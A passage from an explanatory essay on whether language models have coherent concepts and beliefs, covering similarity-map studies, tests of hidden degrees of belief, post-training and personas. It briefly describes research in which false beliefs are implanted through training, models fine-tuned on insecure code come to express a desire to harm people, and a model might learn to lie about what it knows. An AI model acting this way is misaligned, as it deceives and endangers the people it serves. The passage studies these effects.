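| Feature lists | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplet choices | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Pairwise ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

GPT-3's feature lists matched the human maps well, but its ratings did not, and they accounted for less than half the variation in its other two maps. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model may have no coherent conceptual "core" behind its behaviour. They think the design of such models makes this likely, because the network computes its representation of each word from the surrounding text.

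However, nearly all of this incoherence comes from one task, rating pairs on a seven-point scale. GPT-3's maps from feature lists and triplets scored 0.72 against each other, the same as the lowest human score. GPT-3 may have been bad at using the scale, and a person who misunderstood it would also produce a strange map without having strange concepts. The human ratings also combined ten people's answers for each pair, whereas Suresh and colleagues don't mention averaging repeated ratings from GPT-3.

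Results from two of Google's open models make this explanation more plausible. Both FLAN-T5-XXL and FLAN-UL2 chose the alligator when asked whether an alligator or a spanner was more similar to a shovel. When the options were a caiman and a crocodile, FLAN-UL2 output "Dangerous". These look like failures to do the task rather than unusual views about which things are similar.

GPT-3 probably accepted too many features as true, as Macaw did when it called a poodle a bathroom. GPT-3 had listed fewer than 5 per cent of the possible combinations of thing and feature, but when asked about each one, it accepted 45 per cent. Most features of a snake don't apply to a hammer, so even a lenient answerer should accept little more than half. To reach 45 per cent without mistakes, nearly every feature of one reptile would have to apply to nearly all the others. A map can evidently resemble the human one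 even if many of the statements behind it are false, as long as the errors leave the main division intact.

Asking some of the models to reason step by step brought their maps closer to the human ones. It made maps from the same model more consistent with each other in only some cases, and they were never as consistent as the human maps.

### Tests of newer models

Researchers still cite this result as a fact about language models in general. For example, *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) contrasts the stability of human concepts across cultures with the "task-dependent variation" of models. But GPT-3 is several generations old. Newer studies cover parts of the three-task comparison, but no published study appears to repeat all of it on recent models.

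*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) used only the triplet task, but with 77 open models. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. The researchers compared the models' maps with one from 12,340 people to find out which features of a model make its concepts more human-like.

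Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the best predictor of how well a model matched people. Larger models matched people better, but size made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for other features, such as layer width. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models with much lower scores on standard tests. FastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did surprisingly well.

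Instruction tuning might change a model's concepts, or it might only make the model better at answering the question. Studdiford and colleagues inferred their maps from answers, so they can't separate these effects. Models that were better at following instructions had more human-like maps (a correlation of 0.68), which fits the suggestion that GPT-3 was bad at rating rather than confused about reptiles. But scores on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning correlated slightly more strongly with human-like maps (0.71 and 0.74), so skill at following instructions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

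These results are more relevant to whether a model's concepts are arranged like people's than to whether the arrangement stays the same from task to task. A model could use the same arrangement in every task even if no human shared it, and a study with one task can't detect that consistency.

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) compared ratings instead. Twenty people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 nouns and verbs from stories told in Mandarin. They scored the words on ten dimensions, such as how strongly a word relates to space, emotion or animacy (being alive and able to act).

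Larger models came closer to the human ratings on eight of the ten dimensions, but not reliably on emotion or animacy. The order of size is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't published the figures, so Hong and colleagues relied on outside estimates and treat the order as a rough ranking of capability. Still, GPT-3.5 was clearly the least human-like of the five models in how it related the dimensions to one another. This is a reason to be cautious about conclusions from GPT-3.5, which Köhler and Neuhaus used in their experiment, and even more cautious about conclusions from the older GPT-3.

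Animacy matters for ontology because the division between living and non-living things is so basic. Animacy was more distinct from the other dimensions in the models' ratings than in the human ratings, where space was the most distinct. A model can therefore become more human-like overall without becoming more human-like on animacy.

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a new cross-task test. The researchers gave eight open models two tasks with the same 5,000 nouns. In one, a model saw a noun and chose the two most closely related words from a list of 16. In the other, it wrote five associations for each noun. The researchers used each set of answers to map how closely the nouns were related, then compared each map with the similarities between the model's internal representations of the same nouns.

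The forced choices had an average correlation of 0.43 with the internal similarities, and the free associations only 0.18. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of data each task produces, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the models used different concepts in the two tasks. Choosing from a list lets a researcher compare every word with every other, while free answers are spread over a huge vocabulary and seldom overlap. A similar problem could lower the agreement between any two tasks, including those given to GPT-3. Schiekiera and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people, so it isn't clear how far human maps would have differed.

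### Concepts inside a model

The same study found that the similarities inside one model resembled those inside the other seven more than they resembled the model's own answers. The average correlation with the other models was 0.74. Training on much of the same text may explain this, though the models also have similar designs.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence for a stable structure. The researchers showed Meta's Llama 3 70B some descriptions paired with words, then gave it a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the word. They changed the examples to test whether the model's internal arrangement of concepts depended on the context.

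The arrangement of the model's concepts depended less on the context as the model saw more examples. The arrangement after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the arrangement after 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.97 after 24 examples. Models that were good at the task also had arrangements that resembled one another.

This makes it harder to argue that a model has no conceptual core just because it processes words in context. But Xu and colleagues only varied the examples within a single task. The examples all had the same format, so the contexts probably became more alike as the researchers added more. The experiment doesn't show whether the arrangement would stay the same if the task changed to rating pairs or listing features.

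A direct instruction can change how a model arranges related concepts internally. Inside many models, the days of the week form a circle in their usual order. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the only valid order was a scrambled one, such as one beginning with Wednesday and Monday, and then examined the models' internal activity at the end of the prompt. In a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, the arrangement had an average correlation of 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the usual one. When the prompt arranged the days in a tree instead, the days formed layers that matched the levels of the tree.

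The model also used the new arrangement. When David and Fomin replaced the model's activity for one day with its activity for another, it answered with the day after the second one in the scrambled order. Smaller models were less flexible, and one with 9 billion parameters kept the usual circle.

This is weak evidence against a stable view. A person can play a game with a scrambled week and still know that Tuesday follows Monday. Just after the model processed the name of a day, its activity still reflected the usual order, and it reflected the new order only later in the sentence. David and Fomin leave open whether the model builds a new arrangement or modifies a stored one. Their results and those of Xu and colleagues are compatible if models have a default arrangement that a prompt can override. Neither study tested whether a subtler cue, such as a geologist's vocabulary in a question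 about glaciers, could also override it.

An ontology has to include which concepts fall under which, and even a perfectly stable map of similarities leaves this out. "Dog" is as similar to "animal" as "animal" is to "dog", although a dog is a kind of animal and not the reverse. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) discusses earlier evidence that the final layer of a model, which produces the token probabilities, also encodes these hierarchies. It extends this work to earlier layers and to longer names, such as Babe Ruth, who falls under "baseball player". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces such hierarchies to which words appear together in text. If that is right, the structure comes from how the training authors used words, in line with the origin claim.

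Models don't seem to encode both directions of a hierarchy equally well. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise relations from a model's internal activity, using sentences such as "The word animal relates to dog", and then reversed the order of the words. If the model fully encoded the direction, the classifier should have done about as well on both versions, but it did better on the relation from the broader word to the narrower one.

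Encoding a category is also different from using it to answer a question. Zhang and colleagues, who tried to make a model call Amsterdam a country, tested this difference on dozens of classes, using only questions the model had originally answered correctly. Their best method, which altered activity across four neighbouring layers of Qwen3-8B, changed the classification in about 58 per cent of cases on average and preserved other facts in about 76 per cent. For links between classes, where one is a kind of another, the figures were about 54 and 59 per cent.

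The method worked better for classes with regular, concrete features, such as airports, countries and currencies, than for broad ones such as food, material and geographical feature (which includes glaciers).

A coherent conceptualisation would require some other facts to change too. If Amsterdam were a country, it would not also be a city in the Netherlands, so a model that changed the classification should also change its answer about which country Amsterdam is in. The benchmark counts that second change as a failure to preserve other facts. A better test of coherence would check whether the changed answers fit the new category, for example whether the model now gives Amsterdam a capital and land borders.

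## Whether one underlying belief explains answers to different prompts

Köhler and Neuhaus infer from ChatGPT's varying and contradictory answers that no coherent view lies behind them. But a model that had a stable view and expressed it unreliably would also give such answers, as people often do. Researchers therefore need more than a count of contradictions to find out whether a model's answers reflect a stable view.

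### Consistent beliefs and inconsistent answers

Psychologists have worked out how a person with perfectly consistent beliefs could give inconsistent answers. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, studied estimates of probability, which often break the rules of probability theory. They suppose that people judge how likely an event is by counting the remembered occasions on which it happened, and that they misread each memory with a small probability d. The average estimate is then

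P + d − 2dP

where P is the estimate the person would give without any misreadings. If d is 0.1, a P of 0.2 becomes 0.26 and a P of 0.6 becomes 0.58, so random errors push estimates towards the middle.

In some combinations of estimates, the errors should cancel. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Suppose that without misreadings P(A) is 0.5, P(B) is 0.3, P(A and B) is 0.2 and P(A or B) is 0.6. Misreadings change these values to 0.5, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.58, but P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is still zero. P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) should also be zero, but misreadings raise it to 0.1, which is d. Costello and Watts found both patterns in their experiments. People's average answers fit the rules closely where the errors should cancel, and were off by a steady amount where one error should remain.

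In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2 to judge the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England. The models' answers broke the rules of probability, though larger models broke them less. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that each model has a coherent hidden probability for an event, and that a general prior expectation pulls its answers away from that probability.

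However, the pattern is weak evidence for a hidden probability. As they point out, someone with no beliefs about the weather could produce much the same pattern of errors by answering 0.5 to every question. The models didn't do that, but the example shows why a stricter test is needed, in which the supposed belief has to predict answers to particular questions.

### Two accounts of belief

The case for such a test comes from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Heddy, who boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on food. These actions make sense together if she believes that a hurricane may be coming. Daniel Dennett, one of the view's best-known defenders, holds that to have a belief is to behave in such a pattern, whatever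 goes on inside the believer.

One objection to Dennett's view is that it makes beliefs too easy to have. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess program would have them, which many people find implausible. Another objection is that two sets of beliefs may explain the same behaviour equally well. Someone could interpret ChatGPT as believing that shadows are concrete but sometimes using "concrete" narrowly, or as believing that they are abstract but sometimes using the word loosely. Dennett accepts that in such cases there may be no fact about which interpretation is right.

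Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss an objection based on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a believer must be able to revise its beliefs when it meets strong evidence against them. A user's correction can change a model's answers later in the same conversation, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the argument may still allow a model to have beliefs while it is using them, even if it has no lasting ones.

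Representationalism, the main rival, holds that belief requires a suitable internal state, such as a stored representation that the system draws on when it reasons and acts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) apply this approach to language models in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, looking for an internal marker that separates what a model treats as true from what it treats as false. The marker should be accurate on questions the model ought to get right, be coherent across related and reworded statements, and work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in producing text. All four requirements come in degrees, since people aren't perfectly coherent either.

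Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to examine a model's internal workings because its behaviour gives limited evidence of what it believes. An experimenter can pay a person to bet according to their real opinion, but a model can't receive the money and may have no desire for it. But researchers can inspect and change everything inside an open model, which they can't do with a person.

Researchers who look for beliefs inside a model have difficulty knowing what they have found. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a classifier that separated true statements from false ones with over 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. A coherent marker could also track what most Westerners believe instead of what is true, and still pass many of the same tests. Accuracy tests need questions with agreed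 answers, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude much of philosophy, including whether people have free will. The question of whether shadows are concrete would be unsuitable for the same reason.

A system may also behave as if it had a belief that it doesn't store anywhere. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* mentions a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, although its code contains no rule to do so. Similarly, a model could reliably sort objects from occurrences without any one internal state that corresponds to the distinction.

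Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, add that classifiers of this kind can't easily distinguish belief from acceptance, where acceptance means treating a claim as settled for a practical purpose. For example, a librarian might file glaciers under "objects" because the catalogue has no better heading. Acceptance may change when the purpose changes, but belief should not. They also mention that beliefs may be fragmented, so that the same believer relies on different ones in different contexts. They conclude that researchers have to observe behaviour across many contexts, whatever they find inside the model.

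Slocum and colleagues introduced false claims to models through prompts and through training. When the researchers put in a prompt that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, the model used that temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But it often dropped the claim when challenged, and its internal activity differed from its activity for true statements. After training on documents that asserted a false claim, a model usually applied the claim in new tasks and defended it when challenged, and its internal activity was more like its activity for true statements.

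The exceptions were claims that conflicted with basic knowledge. A model trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used it in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Using only one of these tests would have given a misleading picture of what the model believed.

### One hidden number per case

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist idea into a statistical test. They suppose that in each case a model acts on a single hidden degree of belief, z, from 0 to 1, that something is true, and that each answer is a noisy signal of z. If they are right, an observer can estimate z from some of the model's answers about a case and use it to predict the others.

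The test would be worthless if z could lead to answers in any way at all, because the digits of a single number can encode any list of answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore allow only simple relationships. For a yes-or-no decision j, they use

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z)), which is negative when z is below 0.5 and positive when it is above. The number αⱼ sets how readily the model answers yes to that question in general. The number βⱼ is always positive and sets how sharply the answer depends on the belief. A yes becomes more likely than a no when logit(z) rises above −αⱼ/βⱼ.

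When a prompt asks for a probability, the answer comes from the distribution

Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

Its average is z, and a larger φ keeps the answers closer to z.

These restrictions follow from earlier work on what a belief must do to explain decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives two conditions. A belief should include everything the agent knows that is relevant to its decision, and a stronger belief should move the agent towards actions that have good results if the belief is true. To illustrate the first condition, suppose a model gives many patients a 30 per cent chance of having a disease but orders tests for only some of them. If the tested patients have the disease more often than the others, the model was using information that its stated probability left out. The paper reports such gaps in simulated diagnosis tasks, but they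 were small for the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model sees a patient's age, weight, medical history and similar details. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this party game, players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model reads the transcript of a game between AI systems, as one of the other players would have seen it. The unknown is whether a certain player is a werewolf.
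- **Social science experiments.** The model reads what participants saw in two versions of an experiment. The unknown is which version produced the higher average result.

Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a choice between "very unlikely" and "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 described the same decision in three ways. Four told the model to act if the probability was above a threshold, four stated how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other, and four offered a bet.

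For each model and domain, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas to some of the cases and tested them on others. In the test cases, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions. They then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers.

The main measure of success was concordance. If a model accepts a bet about one patient and declines it about another, the predictions should give the first patient the higher chance of a yes. Concordance is the share of such pairs for which they do, so guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. A version with two hidden numbers per case predicted hardly any better than one with a single number.

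Asking a model for a probability was a good way to measure its underlying belief. For the best models, that one answer had over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

### A belief of 0.6 and a refused bet

Smolin and Wilder mention a model that gives an event a 60 per cent chance but turns down a bet on it at two to one. A single belief can produce both answers, although refusing the bet looks irrational. The bet wins two points with probability 0.6 and loses one point with probability 0.4, so it gains 0.8 points on average.

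Suppose β is 4 for two of the decisions about a patient. The first prompt says to screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least a third, and the model follows this exactly, so a yes becomes more likely than a no at a belief of 0.33. The second prompt offers the bet. By ordinary reckoning the model should accept at 0.33 here too, but it is wary of bets and usually accepts only above 0.7. The formula then gives these chances of a yes for three patients:

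| Hidden belief that the patient is ill | Screen the patient | Accept the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | under 1% |
| 0.6 | 99% | 15% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | over 99% |

For the second patient, the model would probably state a chance near 60 per cent, recommend screening and decline the bet. Someone who had seen its answers about many patients could have predicted all three from a belief of 0.6. The model holds the same belief each time but turns it into a decision differently. Someone who saw only these three answers might conclude that it had no settled belief about the patient.

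The real results looked rather like this for weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest model whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra. (They note that wariness about bets need not be irrational, since it could be an ordinary dislike of risk.)

This weakens the argument from contradictions in general. A model can contradict itself often and still hold one stable belief per question, if different prompts apply different thresholds to that belief. But this reply works only if the thresholds are regular. If the model accepted and declined bets at random, no value of z would predict its choices.

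### New framings and new domains

An observer could predict a model's reaction to bets just by having seen many of its bets, so Smolin and Wilder made the test harder. They fitted the formulas using two of the three ways of describing a decision, then predicted answers to the third. This needs a rule that every description can share:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold a prompt implies, such as a third for the two-to-one bet, and α and β are the same for every prompt. The researchers also fitted the rule on two domains and tested it on the third, then changed the domain and the description together.

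Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate in all three tests, with concordance close to 1 and roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation explained. Predictions for weaker models became much worse. The accuracy for capable models is the strongest evidence in the study, because the observer could no longer rely on having seen the model answer that kind of question. It suggests that capable models treat a bet, a threshold and a cost as versions of one decision.

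Other recent results seem less favourable to the idea that one underlying belief explains a model's answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that the probabilities models give in separate conversations often break basic rules of probability, for example when two descriptions of the same event get different probabilities, though stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence among models' beliefs about facts, and argued for treating coherence as a matter of degree.

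These findings are compatible with those of Smolin and Wilder, who allow for noise in every answer and mainly test whether the predictions rank cases correctly. A model could rank patients almost perfectly and still give probabilities that are inconsistent with one another. Their result therefore supports the claim that the model has approximate degrees of belief, which is weaker than the claim that those beliefs are perfectly coherent.

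### Beliefs that change during reasoning

A model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and chance affects what it writes, so two copies that start from the same evidence may reach different opinions. Smolin and Wilder tested this on 30 cases per domain with DeepSeek V3.2 and a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They had each model reason about a case five times without giving a number, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, which gave 25 answers per case.

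About half of the variation in the model's answers within a case came from which piece of reasoning it had written, and the rest appeared even when the reasoning was identical. In a related test, answers from one line of reasoning helped to predict decisions from another, but answers from the same line usually predicted them better.

So part of the belief belongs to the model and part to a particular run of it. This could also explain ChatGPT's answers about glaciers, if ChatGPT formed a view in each session and kept to it. A persona might be a third possible holder of the belief.

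Consistent answers don't guarantee a stable belief either. In Luo and colleagues' guessing game, models could change their secret target without contradicting their earlier answers.

### From patients to glaciers

Smolin and Wilder's questions all have definite answers. For example, a patient either has kidney disease or doesn't, and a doctor could find out. But the question of whether a glacier is an object may have no definite answer, and no result could settle a bet on it.

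The prompts also supply most of the evidence. Every kidney prompt lists the patient's age and medical history, so the answers agree partly because they respond to the same details. A model that weighed those details the same way each time would do well without any prior opinion about the patient. The coherence claim, however, is about views a model already has from training. The results show that strong models can form a usable belief from a page of evidence, but not that they have settled views on subjects the prompt doesn't cover.

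A version for ontology would have to leave the evidence out. A researcher could choose several hundred things, including disputed ones such as glaciers, flames, waves, shadows and traffic jams, and give the model only their names. Stones and explosions would be too easy, since almost any method would separate them, much as tools and reptiles were easy to tell apart in the study of GPT-3's concepts. For each thing, the prompts might include:

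- a request for the probability that it is an object rather than an occurrence
- a choice of where to list it in a catalogue with a section for each
- the same choice with an instruction about how sure to be before listing something as an object
- questions that don't mention categories, such as whether it makes sense to ask how much the thing weighs or when it took place

The researcher would use some of the answers to estimate one hidden number for each thing, then try to predict the remaining answers from those numbers. Predicting the answers that don't mention categories would be especially informative, because those answers are closest to how ChatGPT sorted the monkey from the hammer.

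The instructions about how sure to be could also separate a degree of belief from a mixture of authors. Suppose a model treats glaciers as objects with a hidden belief of 0.7. It should usually list them as objects when the instruction asks for at least 50 per cent confidence, and usually refuse when it asks for 90. Now suppose instead that the model reproduces a mixture in which seven in ten authors are certain that glaciers are objects and the rest are certain that they aren't. It should list them as objects about 70 per cent of the time under either instruction, because authors who are certain pass both thresholds and the others pass neither. (This assumes that the instruction doesn't itself favour one group of authors.)

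A good fit would show only that the model has a stable opinion about each thing on one question. A coherent ontology also requires those opinions to be consistent with each other. For example, if nothing is both an object and an occurrence, the hidden numbers for "a glacier is an object" and "a glacier is an occurrence" can't add up to more than one. To check whether the model has one stable view or several, the researcher could use numbers estimated from everyday questions to predict its answers to questions in a geologist's vocabulary.

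A good fit also wouldn't show where the beliefs came from. Probably no training author wrote about the werewolf in a particular game, so a model's belief about that player can't be copied from an author, although its way of interpreting the evidence may come from authors.

Later training can also produce coherence. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) asked six small models for probabilities, then added costs for wrong decisions to the same cases. In one case, supporting a student who didn't need it cost 100, and failing to support one who then dropped out cost 1,000. A model should therefore offer support whenever it estimates the risk of dropping out at 9.1 per cent or more.

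The small models often changed their stated probabilities once the costs appeared, and chose actions that didn't follow from those probabilities. Further training made them much more coherent, even in subjects the training hadn't covered. The training examples kept each model's original probabilities and taught it to act on them. A model can therefore become more coherent without learning anything new about what the people who wrote its training text believed.

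The method Slocum and colleagues used to implant false claims could test more directly where a belief comes from. A researcher could train one copy of a model on documents that treat glaciers as objects and another on documents that treat them as occurrences, then estimate the hidden numbers for each copy. If the glacier numbers moved in opposite directions in the two copies, and the numbers for ice sheets and rivers moved the same way as the glacier number in each, the documents would have changed a connected set of beliefs. A change in the glacier number alone would mean that the model had learned a fact about one word.

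## Whose views appear, and how later training and assigned roles change them

A developer who trained one copy of a model to treat glaciers as objects and another to treat them as occurrences would be deciding in advance which authors each copy follows. Developers of assistants routinely make similar decisions about other subjects. An assistant's answers may therefore express the views of the people who shaped its later training, or of whoever wrote the instructions at the start of the conversation, rather than the combined views of the authors it was trained on.

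### From base model to assistant

A base model can already work as a crude assistant. If the prompt looks like a transcript in which someone helpful answers questions, the most likely continuation is another helpful answer. Post-training makes this behaviour reliable, usually in two steps. Developers first train the model to predict the text of example conversations. They then have people or other models compare alternative answers, and train the model to favour the kind of answer these judges prefer.

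Selecting which of a model's answers to use for further training can greatly change how often it expresses each view. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a question, a second model trained on human preferences scores them, and developers train the model further on only the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a base model calls a glacier an object 70 per cent of the time and an occurrence 30 per cent, and the scoring model rates "object" slightly higher. If the developers keep the best of four answers, they keep "occurrence" only if all four give that answer, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent. If the scoring model instead rates "occurrence" slightly higher, they keep that answer with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent, so the minority view becomes the majority view among the kept answers. The size of the difference in scores doesn't matter,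 because the developers keep whichever answer ranks highest.

So the raters matter, and so do the people who write guidelines for a model's behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has written a "constitution" describing the character it wants Claude to have. Developers also train models on text that other models have generated, including stories about AI systems that behave admirably. A program writes these stories, but a few people at the company decide what they should be about.

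### One character among many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model has to learn many different characters' beliefs and ways of talking to predict novels, speeches and forum arguments. They call these characters personas. In their account, post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. They acknowledge that the idea isn't new, and cite earlier work including Andreas's small network, which learned three types of author and wrote as one of them at a time.

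Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior in unrelated areas. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also produce text expressing a desire to harm people. A model trained to use archaic bird names writes that the United States has 38 states. A person who used those names probably lived in the nineteenth century and would have given that number.

The same Bayesian calculation as in the virus example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model gives nineteenth-century writers a weight of 1 per cent. They use the old name for a bird half the time, while modern writers use it once in 200 times. Seeing the old name once raises the weight of the nineteenth-century writers to about 50 per cent, and seeing it again raises it to 99. A prompt has this effect for one conversation, whereas training makes it permanent. Marks and colleagues discuss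 the idea that all fine-tuning works like this, but think the claim is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

The persona account also explains why the model doesn't become generally malicious when the prompts in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code. A decent programmer might well write insecure code on request, so these examples are no longer evidence of a bad character.

Assistants also describe themselves as human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. No developer would train a model to make this mistake about what it is, so the obvious source is the human authors in its training data, for whom "our ancestors" was correct.

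Research on models' internal activity also supports this account. When researchers strengthen features that are active while a model processes text about a sarcastic person, the Assistant becomes sarcastic. One study found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that features learned in pre-training may be easier to recognise, which would make the account look better supported than it is.

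### How far the persona account goes

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. At one extreme, the model might have its own goals and only play the Assistant. At the other, it might be a neutral simulator, with all the goals belonging to the character. They don't think current evidence shows where between these extremes the truth lies, and they expect that much more post-training could make the persona account less accurate.

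One of their experiments is evidence against the view that the model is a purely neutral simulator. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model tends to favour and one it tends to refuse. Although the model was completing the user's words, in one version it assigned 88 per cent probability to the outcome leading to its favoured task and 1 per cent to the other. Over many versions, the base model mostly stayed near 50 per cent. The Assistant's preferences evidently also affected how the model completed the user's text.

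A model might also switch characters depending on the topic, which matters more for ontology. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that knows two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to lie as Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who would be telling the truth, whenever the Olympics come up. A model might likewise answer questions about chemistry as a materialist and questions about grief as someone who believes in souls. The assistant's views would then be inconsistent as a whole, even though each character's views were consistent.

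Their explanation of contradictions is less convincing. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. They suggest that the model had learned conflicting things about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it says no to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. That may be right, but a similar explanation would fit almost any contradiction.

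If the account is roughly correct, an assistant no more represents the views of all its training authors than one character in a novel represents the views of everyone the novelist has met. The origin claim still holds, since the character is made largely of material from those authors. The matching claim becomes unlikely for assistants, whether or not it holds for base models. The coherence claim could be partly right, because an assistant that plays one character could have a fairly consistent outlook, but that consistency would not support the idea that training had combined all the authors' outlooks into one.

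### Eight models take two surveys

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) used two surveys from human psychology to test eight assistants' views about the world. The models came from six companies and included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers gave each model each survey ten times and asked every question in a separate conversation.

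The first survey has 18 statements, such as "Most things in life are kind of boring", and six answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It gives a score from 0 to 5 for each of four basic beliefs: that the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. "Alive" means that events have a purpose and don't just happen mechanically. Earlier researchers had given the survey to 5,171 adults.

On average, the models scored below people on all four beliefs. The gap was largest for "alive" and smallest for "enticing". Claude Opus 5 was an exception, close to the human average on the other three. The scores varied little when a model repeated the survey, and paraphrasing every statement hardly changed them (a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of scores), so they don't depend on the exact wording.

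The result for "alive" may partly reflect views about the speaker rather than the world. Two of the five statements for "alive" are that events often seem to happen in order to help "me" and that the universe needs "me" for something important. An assistant has reasons to disagree with these that a human author would not have.

The second survey covers ontology more directly. Its 42 questions offer 119 possible positions in total, on topics including whether reality has a spiritual dimension or consists only of matter and energy, whether reality is fundamentally many things or one, and whether nature is conscious. The models agreed completely on 53 of the positions, meaning that every model chose the position every time or no model ever did. They all described human nature as complex, people as interdependent, political and economic systems as unjust, and life as worth affirming. They disagreed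 most about questions such as whether morality has a source beyond humans and whether mechanisms are the best way to explain things. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both Chinese models, endorsed putting the group before the individual.

Counting positions rather than questions makes the agreement look somewhat greater. The question about God has four possible answers, so if every model always chose agnosticism, that would count as four agreed positions. No one has given this version of the survey to a large human sample, so it isn't clear how many of the 53 positions people would also agree on.

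The models were more consistent with themselves than with one another. Two runs of the same model differed on 13 per cent of questions on average, and runs of two different models differed on 22 per cent. Each assistant therefore has its own recognisable outlook, though not a fixed one. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its answers to 21 per cent of questions from one run to the next, and Claude Opus 5 changed its answers to 5 per cent.

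### Before and after post-training

To find out where the gloomier outlook came from, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the first survey to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as a base model and after post-training. The human range in this table is one standard deviation either side of the average:

| Belief | Human average | Human range | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.35 | 2.62–4.08 | in range | below range |
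| Safe | 2.88 | 1.97–3.79 | in range | below range |
| Enticing | 3.83 | 3.06–4.60 | just below | no significant change |
| Alive | 3.01 | 1.86–4.16 | in range | below range |

The three falls were statistically significant. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to watch for harm in many kinds of requests may come to describe the world as more dangerous.

The comparison is good evidence that post-training changed this model's answers, but weaker evidence that they had previously matched the views of the people who wrote its training text. Someone who picked from the six answers at random would score about 2.5 on every scale, which is inside the human range for "safe" and "alive", just outside it for "good" and below it for "enticing". The base model's pattern was not far from this. Its answers also varied more between runs, so the researchers gave it the survey 20 times instead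 of ten.

The experiment also tested only one pair of models. Meta's post-training combined example conversations, rejection sampling and direct training on preferences, and the experiment can't show which of these lowered the scores, or whether another company's methods would do the same.

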